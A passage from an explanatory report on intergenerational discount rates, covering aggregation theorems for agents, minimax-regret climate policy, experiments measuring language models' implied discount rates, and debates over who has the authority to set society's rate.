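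The method also gives more influence to planners who doubt their own theory less. If the impatient planner has no doubts while the patient one still gives 10% of the weight to the other's theory, the patient planner's long-run δ becomes 1.5%, the same as the impatient planner's. An AI system that combined its users' views this way would give them a reason to claim more certainty than they have.

In their review of the field, Millner and Heal say that the promising methods of this kind all recommend very low long-run, risk-free discount rates. This agreement helps in setting a rate for long-term problems such as nuclear waste, but it helps much less for the next thirty years, when the choice of method still matters.

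### The agent that never starts work

Pitis studies the problem in reinforcement learning. Suppose each step is a day, and a single agent pursues both activities from his earlier example, work (0.3 per step, γ of 0.9) and play (0.5 per step, γ of 0.5), and adds their discounted totals.

| Plan | Value from play | Value from work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Always work | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
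| Play once, then always work | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and start working tomorrow. But tomorrow the agent faces the same table, so it plays again. An agent that makes a new decision each day therefore plays forever and gets 1.00, the worst result in the table.

Giving the agent one averaged γ doesn't help. Play has the larger reward every day, so the agent always plays with any single γ. At γ = 0.7, endless play appears to be worth 1.67 and endless work 1.00.

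#### The impossibility theorem

Pitis asks whether any method of combining objectives could do better. He assumes that each party (a person or a single objective) has consistent preferences of its own, and requires four things of the agent:

- The agent's preferences follow the usual rules of expected utility. They contain no cycles or sudden jumps, and mixing two options with the same chance of a third doesn't reverse their order.
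- The agent ranks tomorrow's plans today as it will rank them tomorrow (dynamic consistency).
- If every party is indifferent between two plans, the agent is too (Pareto indifference).
- The method works for any consistent parties, whatever their time preferences, and every party's preferences can affect the result.

He proves that no method meets all four conditions when the parties' γs may differ. The theorem also assumes that everyone accepts the same probabilities and that there are at least three plans, none of them a random mixture of the others.

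To see why, let Alice and Bob be the parties and take two plans that begin with the same action today. Let A be the amount by which Alice will prefer the first plan when tomorrow comes, and B the same for Bob. By a theorem of Harsanyi's, the rules of expected utility and Pareto indifference make the agent's value a weighted sum of theirs. Seen from today, the first plan is therefore better by

w_A γ_A A + w_B γ_B B

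Dynamic consistency gives another way to reach this figure. The agent can take its own comparison for tomorrow and multiply it by a discount factor γ:

γ(w_A A + w_B B)

The two expressions must be equal for every pair of plans. Pitis uses random mixtures of plans to find a pair between which Alice is indifferent and Bob is not. Then A is zero, so γ must equal Bob's γ. For another pair, Bob is indifferent and Alice is not, so B is zero and γ must equal Alice's. Both can be true only if Alice and Bob discount at the same rate.

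Unlike Jackson and Yariv's result, Pitis's proof doesn't depend on smooth utility from consumption, so it covers any task with rewards and actions. Pitis argues that in practice it also covers agents that choose partly at random, including language models. His last condition assumes there is no dictator.

Pitis mentions that if some time preference were objectively correct, the agent could apply it to everyone in place of their own, which would avoid the conflict while still giving weight to both parties. This is a form of the prescriptive approach. A designer convinced that δ should be zero would have no γs to reconcile, but would have to disregard Bob's impatience.

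#### Weights that remember

The proof requires w_A and w_B to stay constant over time. That is, it assumes that the combined reward is Markovian, meaning that it depends only on the present situation and action. "Play once, then work" can't be the best plan for an agent with such a reward, because the agent is in the same situation every day. To follow that plan, it would have to remember that it had already played.

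Pitis therefore lets the weights depend on the past. After each step, the agent multiplies every party's weight by that party's own γ:

new wᵢ : new wⱼ = wᵢγᵢ : wⱼγⱼ

Play and work each start with a weight of 1, and after one day their weights are 0.5 and 0.9. Playing a second day and then working is now worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 2.7 = 2.68. Starting work immediately is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, so the agent goes to work. The agent needs only one extra number per party, not a record of everything it has done.

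These are the weights of the original plan, so the agent is consistent in Millner and Heal's sense. The drawback is that patient parties gain influence over time. If two parties have γs of 0.9 and 0.5, the patient one has 64% of the weight after one step, 95% after five and 99.7% after ten. With Stern's and Nordhaus's δs and yearly steps, the patient party has 80% of the weight after a century, the same as its share of consumption in Heal and Millner's model when η is 1.

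Bob may accept this at the beginning, when he cares little about what happens ten steps later. By the tenth step he cares about his present as much as he ever did, but the system almost ignores him. Pitis acknowledges that a perfectly consistent agent follows the preferences of its first moment forever, even though later people may want something else. Giving every future generation a vote at the start doesn't help much, because infinitely many positive weights can have a finite total only if a finite number of generations hold almost all of it.

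The theorem determines how the parties' weights change relative to one another, but not the agent's combined γ. Pitis suggests several candidates. One is the highest individual γ, 0.9 in the example, which would keep the weight on work at 1 and cut the weight on play to 0.56. Another is the γ that makes the weights add up to 1 at every step, which would be 0.70 at first and 0.76 at the next step, rising towards 0.9. A rising γ means a declining discount rate, like the one that uncertainty produces. The choice doesn't change which plan is best from a given history, but it affects comparisons of value between different histories or generations. Pitis calls this "a normative question" and warns against accepting an answer just because it seems to work.

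#### Letting earlier preferences fade

As a compromise, Pitis proposes that the agent gradually forget its earlier weights. He calls this historical discounting. Its strength depends on a parameter that he writes as η, but which is m (for memory) here because it has nothing to do with the elasticity of marginal utility. If yᵢ is the factor that the agent stores for party i, γ is the combined discount factor and nᵢ is the weight that the current generation would choose, the update is

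new yᵢ = m × (yᵢγᵢ/γ) + (1 − m) × nᵢ

The agent never departs from the original plan when m is 1, and it starts again at every step when m is 0. For values in between, past generations keep some influence that fades over time.

Pitis tests the idea on a version of the example in which tastes shift over the first ten steps from constant play to play once every ten steps, with a γ of 0.9. The last column shows how good the resulting behaviour is, judged by the tastes held at the first step.

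| m | What the agent does before it settles into play every ten steps | Value to the first step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | plays for 5 steps | 2.635 |
| 0.5 | plays for 3 steps | 2.932 |
| 0.9 | plays once, then works for 14 steps | 3.105 |
| 0.98 | plays once, then works for 50 steps | 3.198 |
| 1 | plays once, then works forever | 3.200 |

At 0.98 the first decision-maker loses less than 0.1% of the possible value, and later ones eventually get what they want. She loses so little from this compromise because she heavily discounts everything after the fiftieth step. With a δ of 0.1% a year, she would still care a lot about the year 2126 and would lose much more by handing over control.

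Pitis also considers resetting the weights every N steps. In the original example, the agent would then play once every N steps, whereas with a high m it plays once and then keeps working. Either way, the designer has to decide how long one generation may bind the next, since no theorem determines m or N.

### Choosing a policy without choosing a rate

DeCanio, Manski and Sanstad (2022), in *Minimax-Regret Climate Policy with Deep Uncertainty in Climate Modeling and Intergenerational Discounting*, argue against settling on a single rate. They compare policies by regret, which is how much worse a policy does than the best one available if a given rate is right. The planner picks the policy whose largest regret is smallest.

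Two economists in an earlier example valued $1 million in a century at $30,000 and $70,000. Suppose a plan that will pay this sum costs $45,000. Going ahead would lose $15,000 if the lower value is right, and refusing would forgo $25,000 if the higher one is. A planner who minimises the maximum regret therefore goes ahead, without deciding which economist to believe or how probable either view is.

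DeCanio and colleagues apply this rule to seven values of r, from 1% to 7%, and six climate models. They find the best path of emissions cuts for each of the 42 combinations, add a policy of doing nothing, and calculate each policy's regret in every combination. They repeat this for nine sets of assumptions about the costs of cutting emissions and the damage from warming. In all nine, the rule selects a policy designed for a rate of 2%. Peak warming stays below 2°C in seven of the nine cases, even if the most sensitive of the six climate models is right. The exceptions are two of the three cases with the most expensive emissions cuts.

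With the middle assumptions, the selected policy has a maximum regret of 0.27 in the model's units. Policies designed for the same climate model but for rates of 1%, 3% and 7% have maximum regrets of 0.51, 0.92 and 5.13, and doing nothing has a maximum regret of 44.2. A planner who assumes 7% but should have assumed 1% makes a far bigger mistake than one who does the reverse, because damage in the far future has a much larger present value at a low rate. In one set of runs, unchecked climate change reduces the present value of future world output by 42% at a rate of 1%, but by only 0.79% at 5%.

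So the lowest rate on the list strongly influences the result, although nobody gave it a high probability. DeCanio and colleagues chose the range to cover rates in common use. They left out zero because the calculation has no solution there, and used 1% to approximate it. If they had started the list at 3%, the rule could not have selected a policy designed for 2%, and if they had included 0.5%, it might well have selected a lower rate. The 2% result is good evidence that a cautious planner should lean towards the low end of a range, but weak evidence for 2% itself, even though the surveyed experts favour the same number.

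DeCanio and colleagues hope that people with incompatible values will accept a policy that limits everyone's regret. But someone who is sure that a 7% discount rate is right may not see why regret calculated at 1% should count. They also assume that the planner commits to a path of emissions cuts at the start, so their study doesn't show whether a planner who repeated the calculation every ten years would stick to that path.

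Manski (2026), in *Credible Discourse on Climate Policy*, restates the case for minimax regret as a remedy for "dueling certitudes", in which opposing experts make firm predictions from different assumptions. He gives no new estimates but lists the limits of the 2022 model. The model assumes that future emissions without a climate policy and the form of the cost and damage functions are known. It also measures welfare by the discounted total of world output, regardless of who receives it.

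## Experiments on the discount rates of language models

Researchers use a method from psychology to find the discount rate that a language model applies when nobody has set one. They give the model many choices between a smaller sum soon and a larger sum later, and look for the point where its choice switches. If a model chooses $100 now over $104 in a year, but chooses $106 in a year over $100 now, its implied annual discount rate is between 4% and 6%.

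### From 200% a year to 5%

In *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?*, Goli and Singh (2023) ran an early experiment on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They told each model to act as a survey participant and choose between 1,000 tokens in one month and a larger number one month to three years after that. The larger number gave a yearly return of 5% to 200%. They asked in 22 languages, swapped the order of the options half the time, and repeated each question 100 times with GPT-3.5 and 10 times with GPT-4.

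GPT-3.5 chose the later sum 22% of the time, and that share hardly changed as the return rose from 5% to 200%, so its choices don't reveal a discount rate. GPT-4's choices did depend on the return. Goli and Singh fitted a discount rate to them, along with a noise term for the times when GPT-4 picked the less valuable option. The fitted rate was roughly 170% to 220% a year, depending on the group of languages. When they asked in English about US dollars, it was 119%, whereas comparable studies of people had found 4% to 30%. At 119%, $1 million in ten years is worth about $400 today.

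Those models are long out of date. *EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models released between May 2024 and November 2025. Each model had to choose, on behalf of a user, between $100 right away and a larger sum in one month, six months, one year or five years. The larger sum rose in small steps, up to $120 for one year and $250 for five. The researchers asked each question 20 times, again swapping the order of the two options half the time.

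For every rate from 0% to 20%, the researchers then worked out how a consistent chooser would answer, and picked the rate whose answers best matched the model's. A reliability score measures how close the match is, where 1 means that a single rate explains every answer and random answers would score about 0.5. The table lists half of the models. Its last column comes from a separate test in which the researchers told the model which rate to use.

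| Model | Implied yearly rate | Reliability | Accuracy with a stated rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3.8% | 0.95 | 100% |
| GPT-5 | 4.9% | 0.98 | 100% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 5.3% | 0.95 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.4% | 0.95 | 100% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 5.9% | 0.88 | 97% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7.4% | 0.75 | not tested |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 11.3% | 0.84 | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.4% | 0.80 | 97% |

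The median of all 16 rates is 5.7%. The method could not return a rate above 20%, so a model with a rate as high as GPT-4's in 2023 would have hit that limit, but none came near it. The two studies used different instructions, which may explain part of the fall in rates but is unlikely to explain all of a fall from 119% to 5%. Newer models also tended to be more consistent, and release date accounted for about half of the variation in reliability.

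Rates of around 5% look more like ordinary financial advice than impatience. A user who can earn 5% elsewhere should take $100 now over $104 in a year, however patient they are. When Goli and Singh had GPT-4 explain its choices, its explanations mainly concerned risk, other uses for the money and urgent needs, and risk came up more often as the delay grew. If such considerations drive the choices, an implied rate combines any preference for the present with the return available elsewhere and the chance of never being paid, so it can't be read as a value of δ.

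### Converting k to a yearly rate

Another study from 2026 reports that language models discount the future several times less steeply than people do. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, used the Kirby questionnaire, a standard psychological test with 27 choices between a small sum today and a larger one within about six months. Psychologists usually summarise the answers with a hyperbolic curve, on which a sum A that arrives after a delay D is worth

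A/(1 + kD)

Rios-Sialer and colleagues report a k below 0.005 for language models and about 0.013 for people, where a higher k means steeper discounting. They put the models' discount rates at a third to an eighth of the human rate.

In this questionnaire, k normally applies to a delay in days, so these numbers must be converted before they can be compared with the 2% a year that the median expert on discounting recommends. If k is per day here, an eighth of the human figure is about 0.0016 per day. Since 1 + 0.0016 × 365 ≈ 1.58, $100 now is worth as much as $158 in a year, which is a discount rate of 58% for the first year.

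| | Rate over the first year | Average yearly rate over 10 years | Average yearly rate over 100 years | $1 million in a century |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 0.0016 (an eighth of the human figure) | 58% | 21% | 4.2% | $17,000 |
| k = 0.0043 (a third of the human figure) | 157% | 33% | 5.2% | $6,300 |
| k = 0.013 (people) | 475% | 47% | 6.4% | $2,100 |
| Constant 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% | $138,000 |

The models are therefore patient only by comparison with people whose answers imply a rate of 475% for the first year. People do not manage their finances at that rate, and nobody proposes it for public policy. The result is better evidence of how people answer questions about small sums than of a language model's time horizon.

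The last two columns extrapolate a century from a curve fitted to a few months, so they are not predictions. They do show why a single k is hard to compare with a yearly rate, since hyperbolic discounting is steep at first and then flattens. With a k of 0.0016, the rate for each additional year drops below 2% after about 50 years. The discount rate is therefore far higher than the economists' for next year, but lower than theirs between 2126 and 2127.

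Even the lowest of these first-year rates is about five times the highest rate in EconEvals. Rios-Sialer and colleagues worked mainly with Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, an open model small enough to run on a laptop, whereas EconEvals covers large commercial models. The questions also differ, since the questionnaire offers very high returns over short delays. Anyone who quotes a language model's discount rate should therefore say which test produced it.

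### Do the choices fit a discount curve?

A fitted discount rate means little if a model's choices don't follow a curve. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) examined the shape of that curve. They offered models a choice between $1,000 now and a sum from $500 to $30,000 after 1 to 60 months. For each delay, they estimated the sum at which a model would choose either option equally often. If that sum is $2,000, the model values money after that delay at half its face value.

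Mazeika and colleagues then fitted an exponential curve and a hyperbolic curve to these values. A constant discount rate produces an exponential curve, on which value falls by the same percentage each year. GPT-4o's choices followed the hyperbolic curve closely and the exponential one poorly. Across models, the hyperbolic fit improved with general ability and the exponential fit got worse. This trend describes only models whose choices formed consistent curves, because they left the others out of the main analysis.

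A hyperbolic curve can make a planner reverse its decisions. With a k of 0.0016 per day, $130 in a year is worth $82 today, so the planner takes $100 now. If both payments are ten years further away, the $130 is worth about $17.50 today and the $100 about $14.60, so the planner plans to wait for the $130. When the ten years are up, it takes the $100 instead. A group shows the same present bias when it adds up the wellbeing of patient and impatient members, but here the bias comes from a single model.

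Mazeika and colleagues conclude that larger models "place considerable weight on future value", reasoning that a hyperbolic discount curve favours distant outcomes. The curve's shape alone doesn't support this, because over the five years the experiment covers, the weight given to the future depends mainly on the discount parameter k. With a k of 0.0016 per day, a hyperbolic curve removes 37% of a payment's value in the first year, whereas a constant annual rate of 5% removes about 5%.

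A discount curve can also look hyperbolic when the model's time preference is constant. Suppose a model discounts at 5% a year but asks for an extra $1 for the trouble of waiting at all. It would need $101.41 in a month to give up $100 now, which implies a yearly rate of 18%. Over five years it would need $128.63, which implies 5.2%. A possible example is in EconEvals, where Gemini 3 Pro Preview was more impatient over one month than over longer delays. Fish and colleagues suggest that the model's choices took into account a cost of switching.

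Some models fit neither curve. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested open models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo3 families, with 4 billion to 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). They offered sums of up to $85 after delays of up to 180 days. To the answers they fitted

P(later) = σ(b₀ + b₁ × delay + b₂ × premium)

where the premium is the percentage by which the later sum exceeds the earlier one, and σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. In normal discounting, b₁ is negative and b₂ is positive, so a longer wait needs a larger premium.

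Most of the models did not show this pattern, and Qwen3-4B even needed a smaller premium for a longer wait. The clearest exception was Qwen3-8B, although its choices showed little discounting over short delays. When Qwen3-4B reasoned before answering, its choices between a sure sum and a gamble closely followed the expected payout, but its choices about time were still not sensible. The failure is therefore not a general inability to compare sums of money.

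The choice of questions may partly explain these results. In one of the two sets, even the least generous offer, $6 today or $7 in six weeks, pays about 280% a year for waiting. A model with the 5% rate typical of EconEvals should always wait, so the few times it didn't would be mistakes, and a curve fitted to them could slope in any direction. A fairer test for patient models would include offers close to the point where they are indifferent, as EconEvals does.

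### What changes the implied rate

Fish and colleagues gave the user one of 36 names to check whether an irrelevant detail would change the results. Across the six models they tested, the name accounted for about 0.3% of the variation in implied discount rates, and the choice of model accounted for 98%. Gemini 3 Pro Preview was the only model whose rate differed significantly with the gender the name suggested.

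Language had a much larger effect in 2023. GPT-4 chose the later sum 29% of the time in Malay but only 5% of the time in Russian. The ranking of languages changed considerably between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so it is a poor guide to how patient the speakers of each language are. Goli and Singh did find slightly lower discount rates in languages such as German and Mandarin, which can describe the future without a future tense, in line with some research on people.

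Asking a model to reason step by step also changes its discount rate, though not always in the same direction. When Goli and Singh asked GPT-4 to do this, it chose the later option 34.5% of the time, up from 16%, and its implied rate fell to between about 120% and 147%. Rios-Sialer and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning increased present bias in a 4-billion-parameter model but made an 8-billion-parameter model more patient. A developer who turns on a reasoning mode to improve a model's arithmetic might therefore unintentionally change its implied discount rate.

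The robustness checks in *Utility Engineering* don't settle how stable these rates are. Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o and a smaller version ranked outcomes in much the same way after changes of language, wording and punctuation. But the checks covered preferences in general, over outcomes as different as receiving a kayak and a shutdown of the US government, and a model could rank such outcomes consistently while its discount curve changed. Fish and colleagues also leave open whether a rate measured in their test carries over to other settings.

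### Following a stated rate or deadline

A designer who distrusts a model's default discount rate can state one in the prompt. Fish and colleagues tested this separately by adding a sentence saying that the user wanted decisions consistent with a given interest rate, which they varied from 1% to 20%. They used sums close to the point of indifference, where mistakes are most likely. At 5%, compounded continuously, $100 now is worth $105.13 in a year, so the model should take the $100 when the alternative is $104 or $105 and wait when it is $106 or $107.

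The 15 models in this test chose correctly 94% to 100% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro Preview made almost no mistakes, even though its implied rate was 11.3%. A model can therefore apply a rate much lower than its default, and specifying the rate removes most of the variation between models, at least for simple choices.

But the test gives the model the rate and the sums in the same short message, so it doesn't show whether a model would keep to 2% while drafting a hundred-page flood plan, or whether it would interpret "give future generations equal weight" as δ = 0 or r = 0.

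A deadline is an even simpler instruction about time, since anything that arrives after it has no value. Rios-Sialer and colleagues tested how 30 models handle deadlines, using 960 investment questions. Each question offered a choice between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum ($100,000, $300,000 or $500,000) in ten years. When the deadline is between one and five years away, only the $20,000 can arrive in time, so it is the right answer however patient the model is.

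In 47% to 53% of these cases, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 picked the sum that would arrive too late. The rate was near 50% because the model's answer depended on the order of the options, which the researchers varied. The size of the reward made almost no difference, even though the implied return ranged from 18% to 40% a year. When the question included no deadline, the model's preference stayed stable regardless of the order, so a designer who tested only that version would not have found the problem.

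Only frontier models, the most capable ones companies offer, reached 95% to 100%. They included the Claude family, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Mini. But the smaller Claude models relied on a simple two-way rule that failed with longer deadlines. A high score between one and five years therefore does not show that a model compares each payment date with the deadline.

#### Changing the model's internal activity

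Rios-Sialer and colleagues also tried to change the preference by intervening inside Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, each producing a long list of numbers called activations. Four methods of tracing where the choice arises pointed to the upper half of the stack, especially the 24th layer. In the activations of these layers, time horizons from seconds to centuries form ordered groups. The model reduces this graded information to a preference for one of the two options at the point where the user's message ends and the model's reply begins.

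The researchers then added a fixed pattern to the model's activations as it ran. At the most effective layer, this multiplied the odds of a long-term answer by about 3.4, and reversing the pattern made short-term answers more likely. Stronger versions of the pattern made the text worse. The researchers call the evidence suggestive, and it comes from one model and one kind of financial question.

Even if the method works more widely, nobody knows what strength of pattern corresponds to an annual rate of 2% instead of 5%, or whether the same strength would have the same effect on a question about pensions. A sentence stating the rate currently controls a capable model more precisely. Internal measurements might still be useful as a warning. Rios-Sialer and colleagues propose monitoring the activations during important tasks and intervening if they drift from the intended time horizon.

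### From personal money to later generations

In these behavioural tests, every payment goes to one recipient and arrives within ten years. None of the five studies tests how a model weighs the interests of people alive now against those of people born later. Separate groups of activations for a decade and a century show that a model distinguishes the two time spans, but not how much weight it would give to people living that far in the future.

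These results don't directly show how the models would discount the wellbeing of later generations. A recipient may prefer money sooner because they might die or have debts to pay this month, but neither is a reason for a government to discount a later generation's wellbeing. Most of the sums are too small to change how rich the recipient is, so the results provide almost no evidence about η, and none of the studies varies economic growth. GPT-5's implied rate of 4.9% is compatible with a δ of zero, a δ of 4.9%, or no view about later generations.

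A test of δ would have to hold wealth and risk constant. For example, a model could choose between sparing 100 people a year of illness now and sparing a larger number of equally well-off people the same illness in 50 years, with both outcomes certain. With Stern's δ of 0.1%, the model should prefer the later option if it helps more than about 105 people, while with Nordhaus's 1.5% the threshold is about 211.

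Measuring η doesn't require choices that involve a delay. The model could choose between giving $100 to someone who lives on $20,000 a year and giving a larger sum to someone who lives on $40,000. Switching to the larger sum at $200 implies an η of 1, and switching at $400 implies an η of 2.

Researchers could then check whether the answers are consistent. Under the Ramsey formula, a model that gives a δ of 0.5% and an η of 1 should discount money at about 2.5% if growth is 2%, and at 1.5% if growth is 1%. A model that gives 2% in both cases may be repeating a number common in its training texts. Its answer could also reflect considerations that the formula leaves out, as the answers of many of the surveyed economists did, so the researchers would need to ask for its reasoning and test that too.

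The questions must also specify whose choice it is. Goli and Singh asked models to answer as a survey participant, Mazeika and colleagues asked which state of the world the model would prefer, and Fish and colleagues asked models to decide on a user's behalf. Like Ramsey, a model could treat private and public choices differently without contradiction, using 5% for a user's savings and a δ of zero for a national flood plan.

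## Who has the authority to choose the rate

Baum (2009), in *Description, prescription and the choice of discount rates*, argues that nobody can describe society's discount rate without making ethical choices first. If he is right, telling an AI system to use society's rate is not as neutral as it sounds, even if the designer does so to avoid imposing a rate on other people. The instruction resembles the usual democratic argument for the descriptive approach, which is that analysts should use the public's views about the future instead of their own.

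### What a description leaves open

To describe how society discounts, analysts must first decide who belongs to society, how to find out what each member thinks, and how to combine the answers. Baum calls these decisions standing, measurement and aggregation. He applies them to the usual descriptive approach and to two readings of the prescriptive one.

| | Descriptive | Prescriptive, elitist reading | Prescriptive, populist reading |
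|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | people alive now | those who decide how to run the analysis | people alive now and later |
| Measurement | behaviour in markets | what they say they favour | assumptions linking consumption to strength of preference |
| Aggregation | one dollar, one vote | their own decision process | one unit of preference strength, one vote |

Suppose a town has three residents. Ann has $900,000 in savings and won't invest for less than 5% a year. Ben and Cara have $50,000 each and accept 2%. When asked, all three say the town should use 2% for flood protection. Averaging rates has the defects described in the formal results, but it is enough to show how much the choices matter.

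| How the analyst finds the town's rate | Rate | $1 million in a century |
|---|---|---|
| Savings behaviour, weighted by wealth | 4.7% | $10,100 |
| Savings behaviour, equal weight per person | 3.0% | $52,000 |
| Stated views on public policy, equal weight per person | 2.0% | $138,000 |
| Savings behaviour, plus two seats for later residents at 0% | 1.8% | $168,000 |

The first three rows all describe the same town correctly, but the third gives a value almost 14 times that of the first. The analyst could not decide which row to use by collecting more data about Ann's savings.

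Baum concludes that the two approaches are equally descriptive and prescriptive, and that their names are "deeply misleading". His argument doesn't support "equally". He shows that every method depends on ethical choices, but not that the choices are equally numerous or equally hard to defend. Once an analyst has committed to using market behaviour, she can't report 1% just because she would like a lower rate. This constrains her, but only after she has made the decisions in the table.

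Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, asks the same three questions about AI systems that are supposed to follow society's values. Proposals for such systems include coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's idea that an AI should act on the values people would hold if they were much wiser, and bottom-up ethics, in which a system learns its values from the people it deals with. Baum argues that designers can't "let the AI figure it out", because they have to decide in advance whose values the system will learn and how. A group can vote on who should have the vote, as men in the United States did when they extended it to women, but someone must choose the first voters.

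Time preference is one of Baum's main examples of the measurement problem. He cites a review of 41 studies in which people's discount rates ranged from −6% to infinity. At −6%, $100 next year is worth about $106 today, while at an infinite rate it is worth nothing. Some of this variation arose because the studies asked about different things, such as money and health, but Baum attributes much of it to how researchers measured the rates.

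Even one person's behavior and stated views can conflict. Baum imagines an environmentalist who drives fast. A self-driving car that copied her driving would also go fast, while one that followed her view of how people ought to drive would save energy. Both cars would be easy to build, and the maker of either could claim to have measured her true view.

### From a description to a recommendation

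Suppose everyone accepts one way of measuring society's discount rate. Kelleher and Wagner (2018) argue in *Prescriptivism, Risk Aversion, and Intertemporal Substitution in Climate Economics* that the result can inform a policy but can't determine it, because what people do doesn't imply what a government ought to do.

Prescriptivists argue that descriptivists already rely on abstract reasoning. The Ramsey formula comes from adding up wellbeing over time, and economists justify the addition with axioms, which are general rules that a ranking of futures must obey. One standard set of axioms excludes nearly all cases in which consumption in one year changes the value of consumption in another. People with expensive habits don't satisfy these axioms, so nobody could have found them by observing consumers. An economist who takes δ from the bond market is therefore using a formula that rests on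 argument, and needs to explain why argument is acceptable for the formula but not for δ.

A descriptivist might answer that respecting people's own values, as democracy does, is itself an ethical requirement. Kelleher and Wagner find this plausible at first sight, but they report the philosopher John Broome's reply that citizens of a democracy also try to persuade one another how to vote. An economist can likewise legitimately summarise the preferences people have or argue about the preferences they should have.

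Kelleher and Wagner allow one exception. If the public chooses a policy in a fair vote, the government plausibly ought to carry it out. This exception covers real decisions, not guesses about them. People who buy a government bond haven't agreed to anything about flood defences, so a bond yield doesn't have the authority of a vote.

The same objective may be acceptable in an AI system that advises but not in one that acts alone. If a system ranks ten flood plans and a council chooses among them, the council can still reject the top plan because it breaks a promise or burdens people who did nothing to cause the problem. If the system carries out the top plan by itself, the δ in its objective determines which plan is carried out, and the council has no chance to reject it.

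### Present citizens

Baum quotes the economist Stephen Marglin, who in 1963 considered it axiomatic that a democratic government reflects only the preferences of people who are "presently members of the body politic". One reason to take this position seriously is that a government gets its authority from the people it governs, who pay for its decisions and can remove it. If officials could overrule them on behalf of people who don't exist yet and can never contradict the officials, it would be hard to limit what those officials could demand. Later generations would still count under Marglin's view, but only as much as living people care about them.

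A government can give living citizens the final say without adopting the market rate. Suppose a town has 1,000 residents, each willing to pay 1 cent for every dollar that later people gain. A fund turns each dollar of contributions into $2 for later people. A resident who contributes $1 alone values the result at only 2 cents, so she keeps the dollar. But a tax of $1 on everyone would give later people $2,000, which each resident values at $20. All of them would vote for the tax, although none would contribute voluntarily, so an analyst who looked only at their savings would wrongly conclude that they didn't care about later people.

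Some experimental evidence suggests that people do care in this way. *Climate Change, Intergenerational Fairness, and the Promises and Pitfalls of Artificial Intelligence* (Hauser, 2025) reviews experiments in which many people gave up money to benefit later players, but a minority who refused could make cooperation collapse. In a separate American study, participants with $450 to spend gave an average of $225 to a charity that fights climate change. They believed that 51% of the others were willing to fight climate change, but the true figure was 62%. Hauser is more cautious about a United Nations survey in which 80% of 73,000 respondents wanted stronger government action, because they gave up nothing by saying so.

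Economists used to object that a government following its citizens' time preferences would waste money on projects that earn less than private investment. Robinson (1990), in *Philosophical Origins of the Social Rate of Discount in Cost-Benefit Analysis*, describes a two-step procedure that answers this objection. The analyst first raises the project's cost to account for the private investment it displaces, then discounts everything at the consumers' rate. Suppose private capital yields 6% a year forever and consumers discount at 3%. Each dollar of displaced investment would have paid 6 cents a year forever, which consumers value at $2. If a quarter of a $100 million project comes out of private investment, its adjusted cost is $75 million plus twice $25 million, or $125 million. Because this cost already includes the opportunity cost, the discount rate doesn't have to reflect it. Robinson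 cites estimates of the consumers' rate ranging from 1% to 5%.

The remaining objection is that later people will live with the results but have no say. Hauser points out that they can neither reward nor punish the people who decide for them. Voters who lose from an ordinary policy can vote the government out at the next election, which gives it some reason to consider them. Long-term policy lacks this usual safeguard against a selfish majority, because people born in 2126 can't vote out a government of 2026.

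### The state as trustee

In *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), Arthur Pigou called the government a trustee for unborn generations as well as for its present citizens. On this view, officials should not simply copy the public's impatience. Robinson shows that the idea has a long history in utilitarian economics and the thinkers who shaped it. David Hume wrote that no human quality causes "more fatal errors in our conduct" than preferring what is near to what is distant. Jeremy Bentham blamed low saving on irrational time preference and wanted government to correct it. John Stuart Mill considered time preference and children the two main exceptions to the rule that people are the best judges of their own interests. All of them accepted that people discount the future, but saw this as a reason for government to resist discounting.

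The argument for overruling people's discount rates because people are impatient works best for mistakes they make about their own lives. Someone who saves too little at 30 and regrets it at 60 might well have benefited from a compulsory pension. But a person who gives little weight to strangers in 2126 hasn't necessarily made a mistake about her own interests. To overrule her, the government needs the ethical argument that those strangers count equally, which evidence about impatience can't establish.

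Trustees can also come to feel contempt for the people they act for. Alfred Marshall compared impatient adults to children who pick the plums out of their pudding and eat them first. Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk thought time preference was most flagrant in children, labourers and "savages", though he admitted that prudent men were prone to it too. A family living on $10,000 a year may need to spend all of it on food and heating, and an official who sees only its bank account could mistake poverty for weak character.

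A private trustee must answer to the beneficiaries or to a court. Unborn people can't hold a government to account in either way, so a government that claims to act for them needs some other check. A trustee's duty is also too vague to determine a rate. A trustee for present and future people could weight them equally, which makes δ zero, or give present citizens more weight, which makes δ positive.

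### Proxies for future people

One possible check is to appoint people to speak for later generations. Baum's 2020 paper compares this with a voter who can't attend a meeting and asks a trusted associate to vote for her. But an absent voter chooses her proxy and can replace a bad one, whereas someone else has to choose the proxies for future people before those people can object. Baum therefore thinks proxies bring back the questions of standing and measurement in a more familiar form.

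How the institution counts votes can matter more than how many seats the proxies have. Suppose living members of an assembly all want a δ of 1.5% and hold four-fifths of the votes, while proxies for later people want a δ of zero and hold the rest. If the assembly averages the weights that these rates give to future wellbeing, wellbeing in a century counts for 38% as much as wellbeing today, compared with 23% without the proxies. If it decides by majority, the figure stays at 23%, because the proxies lose every vote on which the living members agree. They could still give speeches and demand explanations, which may be useful.

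Giving each future person one vote would have the opposite problem. Baum notes that the Earth could remain habitable for a few billion years, so later people could vastly outnumber everyone alive today. The living would then have almost no influence over decisions that require sacrifices from them.

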